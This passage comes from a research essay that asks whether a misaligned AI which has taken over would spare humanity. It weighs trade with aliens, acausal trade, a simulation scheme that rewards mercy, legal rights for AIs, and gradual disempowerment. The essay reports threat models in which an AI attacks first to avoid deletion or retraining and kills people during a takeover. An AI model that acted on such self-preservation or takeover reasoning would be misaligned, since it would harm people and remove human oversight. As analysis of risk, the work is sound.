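If caring AIs take over only a tenth as often, the share falls to 47%. The smaller figure is more plausible for AIs that care a lot about people, since they would have a strong reason not to take power by force. Caring enough to spend a billionth of its resources on people would hardly discourage an AI from taking over, because it could seize everything and still spare them.

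## Whether other civilizations would pay for human survival

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. That offer could be small, since pausing for a month to shelter everyone would lose a patient AI only one part in 60 billion of what it could eventually gain. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists trade with aliens as one possible source of such an offer. He also lists stranger arrangements with minds the AI would never meet, though researchers disagree sharply about whether these make sense.

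### Selling humans to aliens

Suppose an AI takes over Earth, expands for tens of millions of years, and then meets aliens who also control many galaxies. The aliens like to rescue species that lost their planets to machines they built, and they offer the AI a galaxy in exchange for humanity. The AI can accept if it has kept people alive or stored accurate records of their brains, but not if it destroyed everything in its first year.

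An AI that foresaw such a buyer would have a reason to keep people from the start. It comes out ahead when:

chance of meeting a buyer × price > what the AI loses by keeping people

An AI that pauses its expansion into space for a month loses a quarter of a galaxy on average. If it has a 1% chance of meeting aliens who would pay for human survival, they would have to pay more than 25 galaxies to make the pause worthwhile. For aliens who own a billion galaxies, 25 galaxies is one part in 40 million of their wealth.

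David Matolcsi argues in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the nearest expanding alien civilization is probably at least 100 million light years away, since it would otherwise have taken over Earth already. Even if the AI and the aliens travelled towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would take about 50 million years to meet. Keeping people alive for that long would mean looking after about two million generations, whereas records of people would only need safe storage. An AI that wanted people only to sell them to aliens might therefore scan everyone and let their bodies die. Whether people stored this way have survived is a separate question.

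### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate, each acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Suppose that humans in an unreachable part of the universe kept control of their AIs. They have more planets than they need, and they hate the thought of people dying elsewhere. Suppose also that an AI has taken over here and wants only to build telescopes. The distant humans work out that AIs like this probably exist and predict how one would behave. If they predict that it will spare the planet its humans live on, they fill ten of their own planets with telescopes. The AI works out that such humans probably exist, so it spares Earth, giving up one planet because it expects ten planets' worth of telescopes elsewhere.

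The deal fails if the humans would build the telescopes anyway, because the AI would then do better by taking Earth as well. Their prediction has to depend on what the AI will really do, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability q, the AI can expect:

- 10q planets of telescopes if it spares Earth
- 1 + 10(1 − q) planets of telescopes if it takes Earth

Sparing Earth is better when q is above 55%.

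Philosophers have argued about a similar choice, Newcomb's problem, since 1969. A predictor shows you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it brings about, recommends taking both boxes because your choice cannot change what is in them. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect if you learned you had chosen it, recommends taking only the closed box because people who do that nearly always get the $1 million. An AI that followed causal decision theory would ignore the distant humans because it cannot affect telescopes in a place it can never reach.

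### Choices as evidence about similar minds

Evidential cooperation doesn't require predicting a particular partner. *Decisions are not about changing the world* includes a small version, the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent and her twin must each choose whether to cooperate, which gives the other $10, or refuse, which gives herself $1. If the twins think almost identically, each can expect to get $10 if she cooperates and $1 if she refuses.

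A large enough universe would contain many minds that reason much as the AI does. If the AI makes a small sacrifice for what others value, this is evidence that those minds are making similar sacrifices, some of which benefit the AI. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks this is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilization. Soares replied that the idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely.

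Much depends on which minds resemble the AI. Suppose 1,000 minds reason alike. Of these, 900 are AIs that care nothing for the species that built them, and 100 are civilizations that kept control of their AIs and want such species to survive. If they all cooperate, each AI gives up one planet to spare its makers, and each civilization spends 20 planets on the AIs' goals:

(100 × 20) ÷ 900 = 2.2 planets for each AI

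Every AI gets back more than twice what it gave up. But if an AI's choice is evidence only about other AIs, sparing its makers is evidence that 899 other AIs are sparing theirs, which doesn't benefit it. The argument therefore works only if AIs reason similarly to evolved creatures, at least on this question, and nobody knows how similarly they would reason.

An AI that killed its makers could not count on this generosity. A reader of *Acausal normalcy* explains that anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement automatically stops being a partner in it.

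### A simulation that rewards mercy

Matolcsi proposes giving AIs a more concrete reason to be merciful. Earlier versions of his idea go back at least to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses one under the name "anthropic capture". The proposal works as follows:

1. In some futures, humans build a superintelligence that does what they want, and they settle a large part of the universe.
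2. They use a small share of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, the humans use real planets under a sky of fake stars.
3. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the humans watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building a rival AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real.
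4. If it does all this, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, they stop it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.
5. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell its situation from the simulated ones, so it makes the same commitment. It can then conquer the rest of the universe. As it expands, it grows more confident that its world is real, but the commitment already binds it.

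Suppose the AI gives a probability s to being in such a simulation. It gains ten planets if it is and loses one if it isn't, so it should show mercy when:

10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11

A 9% chance of being in a simulation is enough to give the AI reason to spare humans. Matolcsi expects the chance to be much higher, because the simulators can run enough simulations to outnumber the real cases.

This version could also work on an AI that follows causal decision theory, because if the AI is in a simulation, sparing humans causes the reward. The AI only has to take seriously the possibility that it is in one.

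Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it permanently left some humans alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran their uploads in a good virtual world. He would add up to ten more planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't really object to. He also thinks the simulators should preferably make the simulated people unconscious or have willing actors play them. If that is impossible, they should give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad to have existed.

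The figure of ten planets is a placeholder, because the AI's main loss would come from delay, and even a year's delay puts whole galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its reachable resources. If aliens were expanding towards us from every side, they would also take territory that the AI could otherwise have had, and the loss would be about three times that. If the eight billion people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them could make up a loss of one part in 100 million with their shares.

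### What has to be true

All these arrangements have some requirements in common:

- Somebody with resources to spare wants humans to survive, and will pay more than the AI loses by sparing them.
- The payment depends on what the AI really does, which the payer can observe or predict.
- The AI values the payment, even if it arrives in an unreachable place or millions of years later.
- The AI works this out before people are dead.
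- Nobody offers more for a different use of humans.

Greenblatt puts the chance that trade supplies an incentive at 75%, assuming that the AI cares about distant trade and that nobody outbids those who would pay for human survival. If there were only one possible payer and the other three requirements were independent, each would need a probability of about 91%, since 0.91³ is about 0.75. With several possible payers, these probabilities could be lower, because only one payer has to meet every requirement.

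### How many successful civilizations there are

Soares wrote an essay in 2022 arguing that decision theory would not save humanity from a misaligned AI, and Matolcsi was partly answering him. One of Soares's objections is that there may be almost no successful humans who could pay for our survival. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, random events at the atomic scale split the universe into branches, and humans might keep control of AI in some of them. But a 20% chance of success could mean a 20% chance that humans succeed in nearly all branches and an 80% chance that they succeed in almost none, rather than that they succeed in 20% of branches.

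Soares gives the example of a humanity that would have succeeded if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had turned out differently. The successful branches would make up one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total, or about one in 4 × 10²². If there are 10²¹ stars within reach and the successful humans gave away all of them, an AI that weighted each branch by its share of the total would value the gift at about a fortieth of a star.

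The same reasoning gives a price for any share of successful branches. If humans succeed in a share w of branches, and an AI loses a share c of its resources by sparing people, the successful humans can compensate all the AIs in the other branches by paying:

share of their resources = c × (1 − w) ÷ w

| Branches where humans keep control | Payment to offset a one-month delay | Payment to offset a one-year delay |
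|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 17% | more than they have |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | more than they have | more than they have |

The trade takes few resources unless successful branches are extremely rare. In the discussion of his essay, Matolcsi and another participant argued that Soares could not consistently believe successful branches were as rare as one in 2⁷⁵ and also think his own safety research was worthwhile. Small accidents decades ago determined whether Soares would be born. If his existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, accidents of that size must change the outcome in at least about one branch in ten billion. For accidents only ten years ago, such as an illness that made him miss a week of work, the same reasoning gives about one branch in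 ten trillion.

These shares are far larger than one in 2⁷⁵, so the reply answers Soares's most extreme number. But a share of one in ten billion would barely cover a month's delay, and one in ten trillion would not. To show that the trade would take few resources, Matolcsi needs successful branches to be much more common than this argument establishes.

Soares agrees that branches that split from ours fifty years ago could have very different fates, but argues that most of the people in them would be strangers to us, who could help an enormous number of other doomed populations instead. Branches that split last year contain people who remember being us, but by then it may have been too late for any of them to succeed. Matolcsi answers that the rescuers only need to have once been unsure whether they would succeed, and to have wanted somebody to rescue them if they failed. They don't need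 to be near-copies of us.

On this view, the arrangement resembles insurance. Before young civilizations know which of them will fail to align AI, they intend for those that succeed to rescue those that fail. Soares expects the premiums to be high because failures are correlated. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* contains the same warning, that similar civilizations are likely to find aligning AI similarly difficult.

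The effect of correlation can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that 90% of civilizations succeed, or hard, so that almost none do. An AI that has just taken over knows that its own makers failed, which makes the hard case more likely:

chance that alignment is hard = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%

That still leaves a 9% chance that the universe is full of successful civilizations, and they could compensate for the low probability by offering the AI about eleven times as much. The insurance can therefore work even if success at alignment is substantially correlated across civilizations, provided that the AI decides while it is still uncertain. If it first learned that alignment was hard everywhere, it would expect nothing in return for sparing humans.

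Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could keep the AI uncertain by simulating societies less competent than their own, or much smaller universes. An AI that saw little chance of human success could then suspect that a more capable humanity in a larger universe was simulating it.

### What else the payers could buy

Successful humans might prefer to use their planets for themselves. Soares thinks one large flourishing civilization is better than two small ones, so he sees little reason to pay for a small one elsewhere. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay said that humans who wanted more people to exist could recreate Earth in their own territory, which would be easier than paying an AI elsewhere. This is a good objection if the payers care only about how many people live good lives, but a payer who wants particular people not to die would see the new Earth as a poor substitute.

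Matolcsi wanted people to promise now that they would pay, because he feared that after a million years of safety his future self would lose interest. A commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books, then ignoring the vow as an adult. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The commenter replied that an extra dollar means little to a rich person today, but people who wanted to create as much value as possible would care about their last planet as much as their first.

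Greenblatt accepts that nearly everyone may have better uses for their resources, but he thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction contributed a modest share of theirs. This is convincing if successful civilizations are common, since the scheme needs only one minority that wants to save humans for sentimental reasons and whose neighbours let it use its own planets as it likes. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his promise because he worried about blackmail between distant civilizations. He still says he will argue for the scheme and help fund it if no serious new objection appears.

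### Competing bids

Civilizations that want humans to survive would compete with others making offers. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch offering to turn its last two planets into paperclips if a paperclip-loving AI here turns its last planet into staples. Human survival is only one of countless things that somebody might want, including staples and giant gold obelisks.

Most of these bids don't conflict with sparing people, however. An AI paid to make staples can make them on other planets and leave Earth alone. The dangerous rival bidders are those who want something done with humans in particular. If one civilization offers ten planets for people living freely on Earth, and a collector offers twelve for the same people frozen in a museum, the AI will accept the collector's offer. Other buyers might want humans in a zoo, or altered to suit alien tastes. A buyer who paid the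 AI to carry out a threat against people might leave them worse off than dead.

Soares therefore expects either oblivion or a strange future after a takeover, because few of the bidders would be humanity's friends. Nobody can estimate the balance among bidders with any confidence. People who value human freedom have at least one advantage, because former humans in other branches would care about us in particular, while few others have any reason to think about our species.

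One of Matolcsi's commenters pointed out that a victorious AI could also compete with the human simulators by running its own simulations, in which young AIs did well by ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to outbid the humans. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, because they value it far above an average planet, but an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up ten to gain one.

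Some AIs might want nothing that the simulators were willing to give. Matolcsi would refuse to give ten planets to an AI that planned to do something atrocious with them, though he would look for a substitute that both sides could accept. He also describes a constantly miserable AI, which might reason that kind simulators would never have created it, conclude that its world was real, and feel free to kill everyone.

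### Whether the AI would consider the offer in time

People are in most danger while the AI is seizing power and starting to build its industry. At that stage it may be bad at predicting what distant civilizations would do. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay noted that those civilizations would know this, so they would have no reason to pay for an early decision that their payment could not have influenced.

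Matolcsi concedes that his offer would not prevent mass killing during a takeover. Suppose the simulators offer one ten-millionth of the universe, and killing a billion people would raise the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the AI thinks its world is probably real, the extra percentage point is worth up to 100,000 times as much as the offer. An outside offer, like a small preference of the AI's own for human survival, therefore does little to prevent deaths during the takeover.

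### Minds that reject the argument

An AI might find this argument absurd. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He guesses that such an AI couldn't carry out a takeover, but admits that some very politically shrewd people would dismiss any argument about simulations. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years, so AIs may not all accept this kind of reasoning either.

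Soares thinks an AI would recognise the real world because it contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build, and because it would be hard to fake how a stock market full of human traders responded to a superintelligent investor. This argument rules out simulations run with present technology. It is less convincing against simulators who own many galaxies, because a young AI cannot know what computers they have, and they could alter what it sees.

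Several commenters worried that an AI open to such arguments would be open to them from anyone. If one simulator could get it to spare Earth by offering ten hypothetical planets, another could get everything else by offering a thousand. An AI that gave in each time would soon lose all it had, perhaps before it took over the world. A sensible AI might respond only to offers from civilizations it had good independent reason to expect. This would protect it from made-up offers, and whether it still spared people would depend on how strong its evidence was that humanity would have generous successors.

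Soares argues that a well-designed mind ignores threats to make things worse unless it obeys, since giving in would invite more of them. Matolcsi tries to avoid making such a threat by ensuring that even an AI that refuses his offer is glad to have existed.

### If only trade with aliens is left

The dispute between Soares and Matolcsi ended in partial agreement after they tried to settle the terms of a bet. Soares had argued that simulators would waste their payments on imaginary AIs because they could not work out which AIs had existed. He conceded that simulators could instead find a young species in their own territory, hide from it until it built a misaligned AI, and then reward the AI if it spared the species.

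But Soares pointed out that the simulators gain nothing by hiding. If they would pay the AI two stars for leaving one to its makers, they could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star, and give them the other. The AI and its makers would still end up with a star each, but the deal would simply be aliens buying a species. Soares still expects many buyers to act on their own tastes, and fewer out of a sense of obligation to species that would have done the same for them.

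Trade with aliens could give an AI a reason to preserve humans even if every argument about simulations and unreachable minds is wrong. It requires no unusual decision theory, because the AI gives something up now in return for a later sale. It does require aliens within reach who want humans, and an AI patient enough to value a sale at least 50 million years away.

Greenblatt's figures show how much this would matter. Take his 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough about people to spare them. If trade with aliens had an independent 10% chance of supplying a motive, and acausal trade had none, the chance of at least one motive would be:

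1 − (0.65 × 0.90) = 42%

With Greenblatt's other guesses unchanged, the earlier recalculation would then give about a 58% chance of extinction after a takeover, up from 22%, and expected fatalities of about 72%, up from 50%. If the AI kept only brain records for the aliens, and those people would have objected, trade with aliens would save nobody by his definition. The chance of extinction would then rise to about 63%, and expected fatalities to about 76%.

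## Whether trade and law would protect people

Apart from any payments by aliens, people might be able to protect themselves by doing work that AIs want done, or by owning property under laws that AIs have their own reasons to keep. Human societies already work this way. Most buyers and sellers trade peacefully even though they care little about each other.

### Sharing a legal system with machines

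The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values with them. He compared the choice to picking a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. People could live well without being in charge if the laws robots used to keep the peace among themselves also protected human savings.

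AIs with different aims would need a way to avoid fighting each other, and property law is an obvious one. Once people owned only a small part of the economy, robbing them would gain the AIs little and might make each AI fear being robbed next. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have another reason to object, just as workers who expect to grow old have reason to want courts to protect pensioners.

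Grace observes that incentives already stop most people with bad values from doing much harm. She expects that as AIs become more capable, incentives will work for a narrower range of values. A very powerful AI would have less to fear from punishment and less to gain from a good reputation.

### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, try to show how law could make peace worthwhile for both humans and AIs. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong aims will normally delete or retrain it. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They define an attack as an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so shutting an AI down counts as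 a human attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs hold back** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Its payoff is 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

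A law against deleting AIs might keep the peace, but only with the right payoffs. Companies could still make the AIs work for them, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AIs would then get 1,500 by obeying while humans got 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight and get 1,000, and humans would rather exploit them than hold back and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack brought only 3,999, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of that to keep the AIs obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by holding back. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise that cost people money for as long as they kept it.

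Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs not to exterminate each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no courts left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as a vaccine formula in return for computing time. In their model, each side gains 3 units of value from each deal, and the deals continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by attacking.

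This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but that is true only of very slight discounting. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, the value of an endless series is:

3 ÷ d

The value of all future deals exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. At 0.1% it is 3,000, so attacking gains more however long trade could last. A risk that trade will end lowers the value in the same way. If each deal carried a one in a thousand chance that machines would make human work worthless from then on, the expected value of all future deals would again be about 3,000.

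The model also assumes that an AI that attacks gets 5,000 instead of what it earned from earlier deals. A real AI would keep its earnings, so it could trade while it was weak and attack once trade had made it strong. Salib and Goldstein would give an AI rights only on the condition that it not use its wealth to become more dangerous, and they oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets. These restrictions protect people only as long as someone can enforce them.

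Even if everything goes well, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to hold back when it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would also help here by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

### When peace is worth more than victory

War also destroys things that both sides want. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better under any peace that gave each more than 40%.

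The same arithmetic works when one side is much stronger. If an AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy 1% of resources, it could expect:

0.999 × 0.99 = 98.9%

The AI would still prefer peace if people kept less than 1.1%. That might be enough for them to live on, since 1% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's equals everything people now produce. But the share falls towards zero as victory becomes easier and more certain. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails for an AI of unlimited power. They intend it for AIs within a wide range around human ability. Such AIs would also need human help while seizing power.

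The evidence that trade prevents violence includes research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade reduces violence between people, but they are weaker evidence about a case in which one side could replace the other's workers with machines.

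### Comparative advantage

People could go on trading with AIs even if AIs were better at every task. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo explained that each side gains by concentrating on whatever it gives up least to produce, a principle called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want hot dogs and buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
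|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time Freedonia takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog. Both therefore gain if Sylvania sells hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours, and they exchange 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Compared with making all of these itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

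Yudkowsky accepts all of this, but the principle compares trade only with no trade. Freedonia could also take Sylvania's land. If the extra land would cut its work from 26 hours to 20, conquest would save it six hours while trade would save one, and Freedonia would choose peace only if the losses from war outweighed the extra five hours saved. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more from the land than from the work of the people living on it.

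The example also assumes that Sylvania's workers stay alive. The principle does not guarantee that they can earn enough to feed themselves. An employer will not pay a person more than a machine would cost to do the same job, and that could be less than the person needs to survive.

Salib and Goldstein agree that much depends on what AIs are short of. Time would hardly limit them, because they can copy themselves, but each copy needs chips and electricity. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live and their work frees its computing time for finding primes. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself and let people "starve in the dark".

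Land creates the same problem, because it can produce either food or power. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Sunlight averages around 200 watts per square metre, so if panels covered that land and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would supply:

2,000 × 200 × 0.2 = 80,000 watts

If a robot that could replace one worker used 1,000 watts, solar panels on the land that feeds one person could run 80 robots. More efficient farming would narrow the gap, but even if crops turned 1% of sunlight into food and 50 square metres could feed a person, panels on that area could run two robots day and night. At present there is plenty of land for solar panels, so farmers can usually outbid power companies. A machine economy that kept doubling would eventually change that, unless it moved into space first.

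### What happened to horses

American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, about three million remained. Comparative advantage still applied, since horses could still do some jobs, but Yudkowsky observes that it isn't always profitable to pay for a horse's hay.

The United States now has between six and seven million horses, mostly for riding, racing and companionship. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that horses survived the loss of their economic use because some people like them, so by the same comparison, human survival would depend on whether an AI cared about people. The essay adds that a capable enough AI could use the matter in people's bodies to make a better trading partner. It also predicts that the number of cows will collapse if people learn to grow meat without them.

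Killing accounted for only part of the fall in horse numbers. The fall averaged about 5% a year, and horses live for 25 to 30 years, so farmers could have achieved much of it by breeding fewer foals, although they also sent many horses to slaughter. A similar fall in human numbers could happen with few early deaths if people had fewer children.

If horses had owned their pastures in 1915, they might have profited from the tractors that replaced them. People do own land, shares and buildings, and could live on rent and dividends after losing their wages. Their safety would then depend on whether AIs respected their property.

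### Whether AIs would divide up human property

If people owned 1% of everything, AIs that seized it and divided it among themselves would each become about 1% richer. The seizure would not be worth the risk if it raised the chance of a ruinous war among them by more than one percentage point. The less people own, the smaller the added risk of war needed to deter AIs from taking it.

AIs might avoid that risk by agreeing on a rule allowing them to take property from humans but never from each other. Such a rule would be easy to state and to check. An AI that feared becoming obsolete might also protect itself in other ways, such as designing its own successor, and would then have less reason to defend every owner who had fallen behind.

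The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated all the assets of its victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent, and used the money to find more victims, according to a history that Salib and Goldstein quote. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant, because nobody could recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. So robbing one group did damage trade for everyone, which is consistent with Hanson's argument. But the confiscations continued, because the Inquisition gained from them and others bore much of the loss.

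European colonists in North America applied their strict property laws mostly to each other. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. The federal government now holds about 56 million acres, roughly 2.5% of the country, in trust for tribes and their members. Trade, especially in furs, had been valuable to both sides for generations, but it did not protect land that settlers wanted to farm.

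The comparison with AIs is imperfect. Imported diseases caused a large share of the deaths, so the fall in the Native American population overstates the effect of losing land. Humans would also have a real advantage because AIs would start out inside a legal system written by people and depend on it at first, whereas the settlers brought their own courts. But the settlers had to keep the land fit for human life because they needed food, water and a mild climate, and AIs would not need these.

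Many Native Americans survived, and millions of people in the United States now trace their descent to them. A dominant group can take most of another group's property without killing everyone, but the survivors then depend on what the dominant group chooses to leave them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control while everyone obeyed the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep some of them content. If AIs can do all this work better, these pressures weaken even if no AI plans a coup.

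Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that kept human generals might fear its neighbours. There might be little early warning. In one simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for some time and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything.

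Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, until almost all activity serves purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the more severe one, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop supplying some necessities. People might still have plenty of entertainment, because cognitive work would be cheap even when food was expensive. They conclude that the process could plausibly end in human extinction, but they don't estimate how likely that is.

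*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then to people being unable to afford to survive. It bases this path on an existing scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it is not independent evidence.

People can starve in this way without a shortage of food. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and that labourers starved because the price of rice had risen far faster than their wages. Other historians think the harvest was worse than he believed, but few doubt that the people who died were those who could no longer afford food.

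*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume technical progress will continue without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This assumption may not hold, because a war, a financial crash or frightened voters could halt the process while people still had votes and armies. Misaligned AIs could also interrupt it by seizing power, in which case the gradual stage would only have made the takeover easier.

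Another possible reply is that loyal AIs would make a slide into starvation much less likely, because they could warn people of the danger, manage their investments and help them negotiate limits on competition. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI follow its designers' intentions is not enough, because a company's loyal AI would still help the company replace its workers. And if the AIs are misaligned, people cannot rely on their advice.

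### Living on transfers

Property rights alone would leave many people with nothing to live on. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of its wealth. If wages vanished, billions of people would depend on payments from governments, relatives or charities.

The payments could be affordable. World output is about $12,500 per person a year. If machines raised it a hundredfold, 1% of the total could buy everyone what $12,500 buys today, provided that food and energy prices did not rise.

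It is less certain that governments would keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to states that live on oil revenue and therefore need little from their citizens. Such states vary widely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. One family has ruled Equatorial Guinea since independence, and most people stayed poor after the oil companies arrived. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government no longer depends on its people's work, at least for some decades. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, whereas an AI-run state might not need them.

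People who lived comfortably on transfers might still dwindle. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be half the size of the last. After ten generations, or about 300 years, eight billion people would have become:

8 billion ÷ 2¹⁰ = 7.8 million

Nobody would have killed them, and there would still be far more people than the species needs to survive. If people freely chose to have few children and understood where that would lead, Greenblatt would not count even their eventual disappearance as extinction.

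### What estimates of takeover deaths leave out

Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes AIs that largely keep their deals, so his estimate of expected fatalities doesn't cover cases where AIs buy resources lawfully, people gradually lose influence, or people live on transfer payments.

A forecast of overall deaths has to include both kinds of future. With a 20% chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity on average, and a 30% chance that people lose control gradually and a tenth of them die as a result:

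(0.20 × 50%) + (0.30 × 10%) = 13%

The total would be 10% if gradual loss of control killed nobody and 25% if it killed half of humanity. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about this death toll, which forecasts of takeover deaths don't include and for which nobody has published a careful estimate.

Better laws could also save lives while making takeovers deadlier on average. For example, if there were a 40% chance of takeover, divided equally between AIs that would kill 10% of people and AIs that would kill 90%, a takeover would kill 50% of people on average. Counting the chance that no takeover happens, takeovers would be expected to kill 20% of people. If contract rights then led all the milder AIs to get rich peacefully and harm nobody, the chance of a takeover would fall to 20%, and the overall expected deaths from takeovers would fall to 18% of people. But the average share killed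 in a takeover would rise to 90%, so someone who looked only at that figure would think the new laws had made people less safe.

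## Survival in captivity, in storage or as copies

Even if an AI has some reason to preserve humanity, people might not go on living as they do now. The AI could seal everyone in shelters, keep a few thousand people in an enclosure, or store scans of people's brains. A forecast of deaths therefore depends on which of these the forecaster counts as survival.

### Greenblatt's counting rules

In the footnotes to his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives these rules:

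- An upload is not a death if the person consents to it, or would be fine with it on reflection.
- An upload is a death if the person would reject it on reflection, even if only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards.
- Altering someone without their informed consent is a death if they would consider it about as bad as dying, or if it turns them into an extremely different person.
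- The same rules decide whether everyone is dead by the end of the 300 years that he allows for extinction.
- An AI that killed everyone and later simulated new humans, unconnected to anyone now alive, would still have caused extinction.

These rules combine two questions: whether a person still exists, and whether they would accept what the AI did to them. Philosophers who study personal identity mostly ask only the first. If a copy of your mind is not you, agreeing to be copied doesn't change that.

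Two views of identity matter most here. John Locke argued in the 1694 edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that a person goes wherever their consciousness goes, even into another body. Derek Parfit developed this psychological view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters is whether a later mind keeps enough of your memories, intentions and character, by whatever process. Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997) the biological view that each of us is a living organism and lasts exactly as long as that organism does.

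### Shelters and zoos

An AI might move everyone into shelters before its industry ruined Earth, and improve the shelters as that industry grew. Nearly all of humanity might survive this way. They would count as survivors on both Parfit's view and Olson's, since their bodies and minds would continue.

In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one participant doubted that most people would choose a barely satisfying shelter over storage or a simulation with a higher standard of living. The participant also thought that anyone willing to use extra resources to keep living humans would probably also care how well they lived.

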